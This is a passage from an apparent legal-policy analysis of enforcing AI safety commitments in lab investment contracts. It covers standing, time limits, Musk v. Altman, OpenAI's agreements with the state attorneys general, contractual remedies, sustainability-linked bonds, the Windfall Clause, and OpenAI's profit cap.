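Courts have refused such claims even when the contract was clearly meant to benefit the public. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, and the owner blamed low water pressure. Cardozo ruled that the owner could not sue on the city's contract, because nothing in it showed an intention to make the company answerable to individual residents. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), businesses had promised to hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles in return for government money. The California Supreme Court ruled that the residents could not sue over the missing jobs, partly because the contracts provided for refunds to the government instead.

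An investor and a lab can avoid this problem by naming a beneficiary, such as a particular safety institute, that may enforce the testing clause. They rarely have a commercial reason to do so, and contracts like Amazon's letter with OpenAI exclude all outsiders from enforcement.

Whether a donor can sue depends on the state and the gift. Traditionally, only a state attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, which is a duty to use property for a particular charitable purpose. California began to widen the rule in 1964, when its Supreme Court let trustees of a charity sue as well. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over the terms of a gift for a professorship in heart surgery. An investor can't easily rely on that ruling because it bought shares rather than making a gift.

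Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if they hold, individually or together, at least 2% of the shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the smaller of 2% and shares worth $2 million. At the $500 billion valuation implied by OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a 2% stake would have cost $10 billion. If a lab of that size listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million, which many pension funds and some wealthy individuals could meet.

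Those shareholders would still have a difficult case. Under the Delaware statute, a director who was informed and had no conflict of interest meets the balancing duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. A release that followed a sloppy but genuine discussion of risk would probably meet that standard.

State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public, so they have standing to sue without owning shares or signing a contract. They can also let a private person sue in the state's name, known as granting relator status. This power covers OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it, but no charity controls Anthropic. The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust wrote in 2023 that its terms could be enforced by the company and by stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The groups that could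 sue if the trust failed to do its job are therefore the ones it is supposed to restrain.

### How long they have

A claimant with standing can still lose by waiting. The limit depends on the type of claim and on which state's law applies.

| Claim | Time limit | When the clock usually starts |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a written contract, New York | Six years | At the breach, even if the other side did not know |
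| Breach of a written contract, California | Four years | At the breach, or on discovery in some cases of hidden breach |
| Breach of contract, Delaware | Three years | At the breach, with narrow exceptions for hidden breaches |
| Breach of charitable trust, as in Musk's suit | Three years | When the claimant knew or should have known |
| Unjust enrichment, as in Musk's suit | Two years | When the claimant knew or should have known |
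| California Attorney General's claims over charitable assets | Ten years | When the claim arises |

Suppose a lab secretly skips a required test in January 2027 and the investor finds out in March 2030. Under the ordinary Delaware rule, the claim expired two months earlier, and the investor could sue only if an exception applied. In New York, the investor would have almost three years left to sue. Delaware lets the parties to a contract involving at least $100,000 choose a longer period, up to 20 years, so a one-sentence clause can solve the problem. Requiring the lab to report its own breaches would also help, because a lab that hid one would find it harder to argue that the investor should have known.

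### Musk v. Altman

Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft tested several of these rules. He filed it in August 2024, and by November it contained 26 claims. The central claim was that OpenAI had accepted his donations as a charity and then turned itself into a business.

Musk had given about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent through September 2020. Much of it went through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose sponsors legally own the money but normally follow the donor's advice. No gift agreement stated any conditions. He relied on emails, such as one from June 2015 in which Altman proposed a nonprofit structure "for the good of the world" and Musk answered, "Agree on all".

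In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case continued. She called it "a toss-up" whether Musk could prove that the emails had created a contract or a charitable trust, which was not enough for an emergency order. But she thought that, if a trust existed, using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business would cause significant and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial on that question.

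The same ruling rejected a claim that OpenAI's directors had dealt with companies in which they had a financial interest. California law reserves such claims for the attorney general and a short list of insiders, unless the attorney general grants someone else relator status. Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, had once qualified as insiders but had since left, and their request for relator status had received no answer. A founder who expects to police a nonprofit lab after leaving it should therefore obtain a written right to do so before resigning.

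In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject Musk's four main remaining claims without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given up his interest by paying through intermediaries. The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied on the UCLA case and on the newest *Restatement* of trust law, which lists a trust's creator among those who may enforce it (order, FindLaw copy). She added that accepting OpenAI's argument about intermediaries would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

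That ruling established only that Musk could bring the claim. The court left for trial whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. He alleged two conditions, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would share its technology openly, and neither was a safety term. The founders had agreed in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but Musk did not present this as a condition of his gifts.

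In the same order, the judge rejected two of the three claims under consideration against Microsoft. The claim that Microsoft had interfered with Musk's contract with OpenAI failed because he had already dropped his claim that an implied contract existed. The unjust enrichment claim failed because Musk had not given Microsoft anything directly.

The third claim, that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, survived. In 2018, Kevin Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge thought a jury could infer from this and other evidence that Microsoft knew of a breach. An investor can therefore face a claim over a lab's duties to other people, even if its contract with the lab doesn't mention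 those duties. This risk might make investors more careful, but it might also make them less willing to ask questions or write down the answers.

Shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI and its founders. He wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and OpenAI's nonprofit status restored (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). After the trial began, the parties were still arguing over whether OpenAI had "solicited" his donations, a question that affected his rights under a California statute (MLex, 2026, *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute*).

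The jury did not reach any of this. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, its nine members took less than two hours to decide that both claims were filed too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found for Microsoft on the same ground.

Musk had sued on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 5, 2021. The cutoff for unjust enrichment was a year later. By then a lot had happened in the open:

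- In August 2018, Altman sent him a draft term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit arm.
- In March 2019, OpenAI announced the new company publicly.
- In July 2019, Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment.
- In September 2020, Musk himself wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not discover the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. He had some evidence for this. OpenAI had told the public that investors' profits were capped, but the cap was above $250 billion. The pretrial record did not show that Altman had told Musk this figure, or told him that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its intellectual property to the new company. The jury evidently thought that what Musk already knew was enough to start the time limit for suing.

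The verdict is a warning for anyone who relies on a safety clause, because labs are likely to weaken their practices gradually too. A lab might cut its testing from six weeks to five, then three, then one. An investor who objects to the first cut looks petty, but if they wait until testing has nearly stopped, their claim over the early cuts may have expired. Each new breach of a written clause can start its own time limit, so the investor could probably still sue over the latest release. Musk had a harder task because he alleged one long transformation and had no text to measure each step against. Friendly reassurances also make it tempting to wait, but a signed agreement to pause the time limit while the parties talk is much safer than relying on them.

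The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

Nobody has therefore decided whether Musk's emails created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Microsoft knowingly helped. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), has answers only to the questions about timing. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict a substantive decision and said it confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. The verdict supports his view that Musk waited too long, but it can't establish that OpenAI kept its promises. The January ruling on donors' standing is still useful to future donors, although other courts don't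 have to follow a single trial judge.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that successful challenges on this kind of issue are very rare. Such appeals often take more than a year. Some of Musk's antitrust claims may continue separately. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that in July he won an order that could lead the judge to consider them. Those claims concern competition and would not settle what OpenAI owed its donors.

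### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware already had standing, which Musk had to argue for, and they used it before OpenAI completed its restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates mostly in California. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year reviewing the proposal.

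Others could only lobby the two officials. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. The petitioners themselves had no clear right to sue.

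In October 2025, both officials agreed not to oppose a revised plan. California's terms are in the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection. Besides the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, the main commitments on oversight were these:

| Commitment | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | A way to replace directors who ignore safety |
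| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release | A power to act before harm occurs |
| The nonprofit keeps access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and operational resources | Information and expertise for its own judgments |
| Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board | Some separation between the two boards |
| The attorneys general get advance notice of major governance changes | Time to object before a change takes effect |

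Mondaq and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) both summarize the Delaware terms. The California memorandum also provides for detection inside the company. It names Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and lets him observe all of the company's board meetings without being a board member, the Associated Press reported. He also receives the safety information that the board gets. Microsoft's observer had similar access to meetings, but Kolter's committee can act on what he hears.

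Bonta can enforce the California memorandum in court because he signed it on behalf of the state. Delaware's document records an official's decision not to object, so if OpenAI broke its commitments, Jennings would probably have to rely on her general authority over Delaware charities and on the charter terms the company adopted. A Californian harmed by an unsafe model would have trouble suing under either document, for the same reason that the warehouse owner could not sue the water company.

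Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, which is a counterexample, but its failure to make the decision last supports his point. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported other experts' and advocates' concerns under a headline that described the deal as "full of holes". OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters asked what further safeguards would keep the foundation independent, according to *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, San Jose Inside's republication of the report.

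The officials argued that they had kept a charity in control of a company that had planned to end that control, and had secured enforceable terms that put safety ahead of shareholders' interests. Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, and that his office would monitor the company closely. Suing to block the plan would have been slow and risky. Musk's suit took 21 months to reach a verdict that left the main questions open.

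The settlement was probably better for safety than a lawsuit, because a court ruling on the old charitable purpose would have had no obvious reason to create a committee that can stop a release. But it leaves enforcement to two elected state attorneys general, whose successors may have other priorities. California, where OpenAI must keep its headquarters, also has a financial interest in the company's success. One of OpenAI's lawyers has since cited the attorneys general in the company's defense, telling the jury in closing arguments that they oversaw the foundation, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

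Under the known notice terms, the attorneys general would learn of a change of control but not of a skipped test. For that they would depend on Kolter's committee, which would itself depend largely on OpenAI's managers. If the managers kept quiet, the first warning might again come from an employee, as it did after the test in India. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general.

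## What a breach costs

Even when someone proves a breach in time, the lab may still have come out ahead. For a company that cares only about money, a clause deters a breach when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Here *G* is the company's gain from the breach, *p* is the chance that someone enforces the clause successfully, and *L* is what the company then loses.

Suppose a lab would gain $3 billion by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. The contract requires it to pay $500 million for a breach, and the chance of enforcement is 40%. The lab's expected loss is $200 million, so on average it gains $2.8 billion by breaking its promise. Better monitoring alone wouldn't deter the lab, because it would profit even if it were certain to pay. At a 40% chance of enforcement, the payment would have to exceed $7.5 billion ($3 billion divided by 0.4) to deter it.

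The longer payment is delayed, the larger it must be to deter a breach. The sellers of Auris waited more than five years for their final judgment against Johnson & Johnson. If the lab expected to pay five years after the release, without interest, and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the payment would have to exceed about $12.1 billion. A lab also can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $5 billion and the chance of enforcement is 40%, its expected loss is at most $2 billion, however large the payment in the contract. A breach can also damage the trust of customers or regulators, but only if they find out.

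### Why ordinary damages fall short

Ordinary damages add little to *L*, because they cover only the investor's own loss. If an investor owns 10% of the lab and the early release raises the lab's value by $3 billion, the investor's stake gains $300 million, so a court would probably award the investor only a token sum. If criminals then use the model to steal $5 billion from bank customers, the customers have no contract to sue on. They might sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the lab owed them a duty of care and that the skipped tests led to the thefts.

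US courts can instead take away the gain from a breach, but they rarely do. The newest *Restatement* on restitution allows this when a breach is deliberate and profitable and ordinary damages give the other side too little protection. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used more river water than its agreement with Kansas allowed. The US Supreme Court ordered it to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses, plus $1.8 million of Nebraska's gains. Even taking the whole gain deters a breach only if enforcement is certain. At a 40% chance of enforcement, the lab in the example would expect to lose $1.2 billion and keep $1.8 billion.

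### Remedies the parties can write themselves

A contract can provide for other consequences, some of which can take effect before the lab releases the model.

| Remedy | When it can take effect | Does the investor need a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed damages | After the breach | Yes, if the lab refuses to pay |
| Injunction | Before release, if the investor learns of the plan in time | Yes |
| Withheld tranche | Before release, if a payment is still due | No |
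| Right to sell shares back | Usually after the breach | Yes, if the lab refuses to buy |
| Change in voting power | Before release, if a failed or missing test triggers it | Only if someone disputes the change |

Agreed damages are a sum the parties fix in advance, so the investor doesn't have to prove its loss. They are useful for promises such as keeping test logs, where a breach causes no loss by itself. But US courts won't enforce a penalty, which is a sum meant to punish a breach instead of compensating for it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. In California, the party challenging the sum must show that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

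A $7.5 billion payment would be vulnerable under either rule because it is calculated from the lab's gain and the chance of enforcement, while the courts look at the investor's loss. If the investor put this deterrence calculation in the contract, the lab could use it as evidence that the payment was a penalty.

A dispute over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter suggests that the investor would struggle to justify the sum by including the public's losses. The merger agreement included the premium that Twitter's shareholders stood to lose in the company's own damages. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that such clauses are unenforceable because the company has no right to the premium itself. An investor has no right to the bank customers' money either. The ruling surprised many deal lawyers, according to *Lost Premium Damages*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation.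 Delaware's legislature changed the rule in 2024, but only for merger agreements.

English courts are more flexible. They enforce a sum agreed in advance for a breach unless it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance, which could include an investor's interest in avoiding a disaster.

The contract could also let the lab release early for a fee of $500 million a week. An early release would then not be a breach, so the penalty rule would be less likely to make the fee unenforceable, although US courts may still treat it as a penalty whatever the contract calls it. But the lab could then pay to skip the tests, and the investor could no longer ask a court to stop the release.

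An injunction here is a court order forbidding the release. In Delaware, an investor has to show that it is right about the breach (or probably right, if it wants an order before trial), that it would suffer irreparable harm, and that the order would do more good than damage. Harm is irreparable if money couldn't fairly compensate for it. Contracts often state that a breach would cause such harm. Delaware judges often accept this wording as sufficient proof, but they have sometimes refused when the facts didn't support it. Courts elsewhere tend to treat it as one piece of evidence.

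When Delaware courts weigh the good an injunction would do against the damage, they may consider harm to the public and to innocent outsiders, as O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Windfall Clause*. This could help a safety claim, because few other parts of contract law let an investor benefit from showing a danger to strangers. Outsiders' interests can also count against an injunction. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a case in which shareholders of El Paso, an energy company, challenged its planned merger. The judge thought the shareholders would probably win but refused an injunction that would have overridden the buyer's contract rights. A lab that had already sold early access to hospitals could similarly argue that an injunction would override the hospitals' contract rights.

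The investor also needs warning of a release, so the contract should require notice, perhaps 30 days. Courts normally require a party that wins an order before trial to post security covering the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The lab might ask for $3 billion. The contract can cap that amount in advance, though the cap may not bind the judge.

Withholding a tranche is simpler, since the investor just doesn't pay. SoftBank took this approach with OpenAI, making funding conditional on a restructuring. If an investor withholds $10 billion, the lab loses less than that because it keeps the shares it would have sold. If it can sell shares to someone else at a 10% discount, it has to give up about $11.1 billion worth to raise the same money, a loss of $1.1 billion. The discount would have to reach about 23% before the loss matched the $3 billion gain from an early release.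 The investor also loses this threat once it has paid the last tranche.

An investor with a right to sell shares back at a set price won't want to use it after a profitable breach, because the shares are worth more. If the breach ends in disaster, the investor will want to sell, but the lab may be unable to pay. Delaware law also bars a corporation from buying back shares if this would impair its capital. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), investors were entitled to sell back preferred shares for about $67 million, but only out of "funds legally available". The court refused to order the payment because the investors hadn't shown that the company could find the money.

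Changes in voting power don't require cash. Delaware lets a company's charter make the votes attached to shares depend on outside facts, as long as it clearly explains how those facts affect the votes. A charter could therefore give a safety-minded trust enough votes to replace the board if a test certificate is missing. Delaware's courts expedite disputes over who holds a board seat. Even if the company loses no money, its managers could lose their jobs, which they may care about more. Giving the votes to an investor that wanted an early release would make things worse.

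### What happened with sustainability-linked bonds

Companies have already tied payments to public goals on a large scale. With a sustainability-linked bond, a company borrows from investors and usually pays a higher interest rate if it misses a target, such as a cut in carbon emissions. Missing the target isn't a breach of the contract. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, counted 441 of these bonds, worth $193 billion, by June 2022.

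The usual increase in the interest rate is 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022), a World Bank working paper, covers 208 bonds issued by the end of 2021. About 60% of those whose only penalty was a higher rate used exactly 25 points, for no clear reason. The average increase was 31 points, on top of an average interest rate of 261 points.

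Borrowers can weaken even this small incentive by setting a late date for the target, which leaves fewer years of higher interest. In bonds that raised the rate for failure, the date came 57% of the way through the bond's life on average, compared with 36% in those that cut the rate for success. The sample had only 19 rate cuts, so that comparison is fairly weak. But bonds with larger increases also tended to have later dates, and companies with high emissions were more likely to choose them. Holcim, a cement company, agreed to pay 75 basis points more on an €850 million bond if it missed a 2030 target. The bond matures in 2031, so if the increase lasted one year, it would cost Holcim about €6 million.

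A borrower may also be able to avoid the higher rate by repaying early. About 65% of the bonds allowed this, compared with 12% of ordinary corporate bonds, but most of these options came too late or cost too much to help. Only 40 bonds had an option that could help. Where a bond charged extra for early repayment with the target unmet, the extra charge averaged about 15 points, paid once. The bonds were too new for Ul Haq and Doumbia to see whether borrowers would use these options.

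Some borrowers could miss their targets and still save money. Kölbel and Lambillon matched 145 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. They estimated that the average borrower saved $7.1 million through a lower starting rate and would pay at most $4.1 million for missing its target. The lower rate may have been temporary, since the discount was significant in 2021 but not in the first half of 2022.

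Lefournier (2023) argues that a larger increase would suit neither borrowers nor investors, and calls this a structural design flaw. Many targets are also weak. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a nonprofit, found that more than 80% of 768 bonds were not aligned with global climate goals, according to InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*.

The most prominent test came from Enel, an Italian energy company and the largest issuer of these bonds. Enel emitted 229 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2022, and its target for 2023 was 148, according to its *Sustainability linked financing report*. It reached 160. The miss raised the interest rate on ten bonds by 25 basis points, which will cost Enel about €83 million over their remaining lives, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the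 sector*. Analysts had earlier estimated €107 million and said this would "barely move the dial" for Enel, as Energy Connects reported in *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*. The rate on a €13.5 billion credit facility tied to the same target rose by only five basis points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

Bondholders gained when Enel missed its target. On the day Enel notified investors, one of the affected bonds outperformed a similar Enel bond without that target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Investors in this position have good reason to insist on the higher coupon but no reason to help the company hit its target.

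The bonds may still do some good. *The Economics of Sustainability Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that companies that issued them went on to cut their carbon emissions about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that didn't. Some of that gap could be because companies issued the bonds when they already planned to cut emissions. Enel's emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by 30% in the year it missed its target.

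The most useful lesson for AI deals is that a payment can be nearly automatic when it depends on a published number. If enforcement were certain, deterring the lab in the earlier example would take a payment of just over $3 billion instead of $7.5 billion. But the usual interest rate increase of 25 basis points is far too small. On $10 billion of debt with five years left, it would total $125 million, and matching the lab's $3 billion gain would take 600 basis points. Lenders to AI labs can get large increases when they want them. The increase in Anthropic's notes to Broadcom is 400 basis points, though no known term connects it to safety.

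AI has no equivalent of grams per kilowatt-hour for measuring danger. A lender could instead tie the interest rate to a step that is easy to check, such as whether a named tester has certified the model. Shareholders receive no interest, but the contract could give them extra shares if the lab skips the step. A more serious difference is that a lab can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, whereas a power company that misses its target can cut emissions the next year.

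### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a payment that depends on success instead of a breach. Under their Windfall Clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the total output of the world economy. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket the company gives away |
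|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

The clause doesn't require any precautions, but it could make an early release less tempting. A lab in the 20% bracket would keep only $2.4 billion of a $3 billion gain, so at a 40% chance of enforcement, a payment above $6 billion would deter it. The clause would make no difference to a lab with profits below 0.1% of world output. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) found in a model of AI development that companies rarely wanted to withdraw their support for the clause, even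 after learning about each other's capabilities. This result concerns companies' incentives and doesn't show that a court could hold them to the promise.

The company would make its promise to a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it for the public. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary damages, because a distributor that isn't paid has lost a definite sum and, as a party to the contract, has standing to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise would bind the company if the distributor promised something in return, such as publicizing the company's gifts. US courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity promises nothing in return. California and New York require someone to have acted on the promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would be enough.

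Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away so much. Delaware courts allow reasonable donations and use the federal limit on corporate charitable deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A payment under the clause could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which earned him over $5.3 billion before tax but were worth far less when granted.

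The estimate of that cost assumes that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. Discounted at 10% a year, its promise would cost about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Shareholders would also generally have only three years from signing to sue, because Delaware courts don't treat each later payment as a new wrong. The argument is persuasive for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, though no court has ruled on such a clause.

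The company might try to escape by moving profits to a subsidiary, which the clause can prevent by counting the whole group's profits. Selling the technology early is harder to deal with, because the price could be too low to trigger the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale wouldn't help because the price would count as profit, which is right if the windfall is already in sight. But on their assumptions, a 1% chance of $5 trillion a year from 2060 was worth about $6.65 billion in 2019. The company could have sold the technology for that price, stayed far below 0.1% of world output, and owed nothing. A buyer that hadn't signed the clause would then keep the whole windfall.

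*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, raises a related objection under English law. If the company broke its promise before the windfall arrived, for instance by selling the technology in violation of the contract, the distributor would have to prove the value of a lost chance. English judges disregard losses they consider "remote speculation", and they won't order a company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. The company might therefore find it cheaper to break the promise than to keep it. The student suggests having agreed experts value the lost chance, or giving the distributor a unique class of shares, which courts are more willing to order a company to hand over.

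O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company earning such profits would be among the world's most powerful organizations and might undermine enforcement. They suggest, among other measures, giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. They also accept that investors might prefer competitors that haven't signed, and that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy. In their view, the clause's advantages over a tax are that companies can adopt it without waiting for legislation and that it can send money to every country.

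The clause is cheap only while a windfall looks unlikely. If the chance in their example were 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, and directors would find it much harder to justify signing. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent because the companies most likely to owe the money will have the most reason to refuse to sign.

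## How a binding clause is ended or amended

A lab that accepted a safety clause when it looked like a small burden will want to get out of it once the burden grows. Contracts offer lawful ways to do this, so the lab doesn't have to break the clause and risk a lawsuit. The table shows whose agreement each one usually requires.

| Exit | Who must agree | Who might object on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|
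| Expiry | Nobody | Nobody |
| Termination | The party with the right to terminate | Nobody else |
| Waiver | The party that received the promise | That party, if it cares about safety |
| Amendment | Both parties, or the company and a set majority of its investors | A minority investor, whom the others can outvote |
| Replacement of the company that made the promise | Its owners, and often the other party | An owner with a mission, such as a nonprofit |
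| Transfer of the assets that the promise covers | Often only the company's own board | Directors who put the mission first |

### Exits that need one signature or none

Some promises expire earlier than an investor might expect. The venture capital association's model investors' rights agreement ends most of the company's covenants when the company goes public, because securities law then requires it to keep investors informed. Unless the drafter made an exception, a lab's promise to test its models would end with those covenants, even though securities law doesn't require such testing.

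A right to terminate for cause lets one party end the contract after a serious breach by the other, usually after a warning and some time to fix the problem. This right is of little use against a lab that skips its tests, because ending the contract normally ends the promise to test as well. The lab may also be able to use such a right to drop its safety promises if the investor misses a payment. A right to terminate for convenience lets a party end the contract without a reason. In many states, courts also let either side end a contract that has no stated duration, on reasonable notice, so a drafter who wants a testing promise to last should state how long.

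A party waives a promise owed to it by choosing not to insist on it, and it can do this through its conduct. Suppose a lab owes an investor six weeks of testing for each model, and the investor knows that the last three models had only four weeks but says nothing. The lab can argue that the investor has given up the other two weeks. Most contracts state that silence is not a waiver, but courts have sometimes found that the parties waived that clause too. The investor can usually restore the six weeks for later models by giving reasonable notice, unless the lab has already relied on the shorter period. The waiver and its withdrawal can both happen without anyone outside the two companies knowing.

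### Amendments that come with money

Cardozo wrote in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration* (1919) that "those who make a contract may unmake it", and he applied this even to a clause that forbids changes. New York's legislature later gave more force to clauses that forbid unwritten changes, but the parties can still change any term by signing a new document. So even if a lab and its only investor call a safety clause "irrevocable", they can drop it whenever both agree.

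The model agreement lets the company and the holders of a stated percentage of the shares amend most terms for all investors. An investor with 5% of the shares who had insisted on a testing clause could therefore lose it if the company and enough other investors agreed to remove it. To prevent this, the investor would have to negotiate a separate right to approve changes to that clause.

Amendments often come when a lab needs money. Microsoft and OpenAI amended their 2019 agreement when Microsoft invested again in March 2021 and January 2023, each time expanding Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, according to the court's January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*. Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 employees at OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). During the 2021 talks, Sam Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy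 to move significantly from the term sheet", GeekWire reported. A lab this willing to compromise is unlikely to defend a safety clause the investor finds inconvenient.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap limited how much each investor could receive, and the nonprofit was to get the rest. The cap was a safety clause in two ways. An investor that had reached its cap would gain nothing from further profit, so it would have less reason to press for a risky release. The cap also would have given a charity the largest profits, which AGI might bring. The court's order gives Microsoft's terms.

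| Date of agreement | Invested | Cap on returns | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

The total matches the $92 billion "target" in Microsoft's planning documents, so the target was simply the sum of the caps.

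The last cap was also due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. At that rate, it would more than double from $60 billion to $124.4 billion after four increases, and reach about $372 billion after ten. The order ties the increases to the 2023 investment, while press accounts of the trial apply them to the whole $92 billion, which would make the cap even looser.

A cap that grows this fast hardly limits an investor's return. Microsoft could have waited decades for its money and still earned more than 20% a year on its 2023 investment before reaching the cap. The increases also penalized caution, because if a safety delay had pushed repayment past the first increase, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft up to $12 billion more before the nonprofit received its remainder.

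In a 2019 email, before anyone agreed to the increases, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap constrained investors much. She expected Microsoft to make its money mainly from OpenAI's use of its cloud, which the cap did not cover.

The nonprofit was far down the order of payment. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported testimony by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Elon Musk. He said that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to meet all the capped claims. The nonprofit's claim was $6.08 billion of that, about 2.2%. Its claim was 100 times the value of the technology it had contributed, a far better multiple than Microsoft's, but the agreement valued that technology at only $60.8 million.

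In October 2025, OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps and turned these claims into ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new company, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Whether that was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Leaving aside the yearly increases and that right, the nonprofit would have received $6.08 billion plus everything above $275 billion under the old terms, and it gets 26% of the total under the new ones. The two are equal at a total of about $363 billion. If OpenAI pays out $200 billion, the nonprofit gets $52 billion instead of at most $6 billion, but if it pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion instead of $731 billion.

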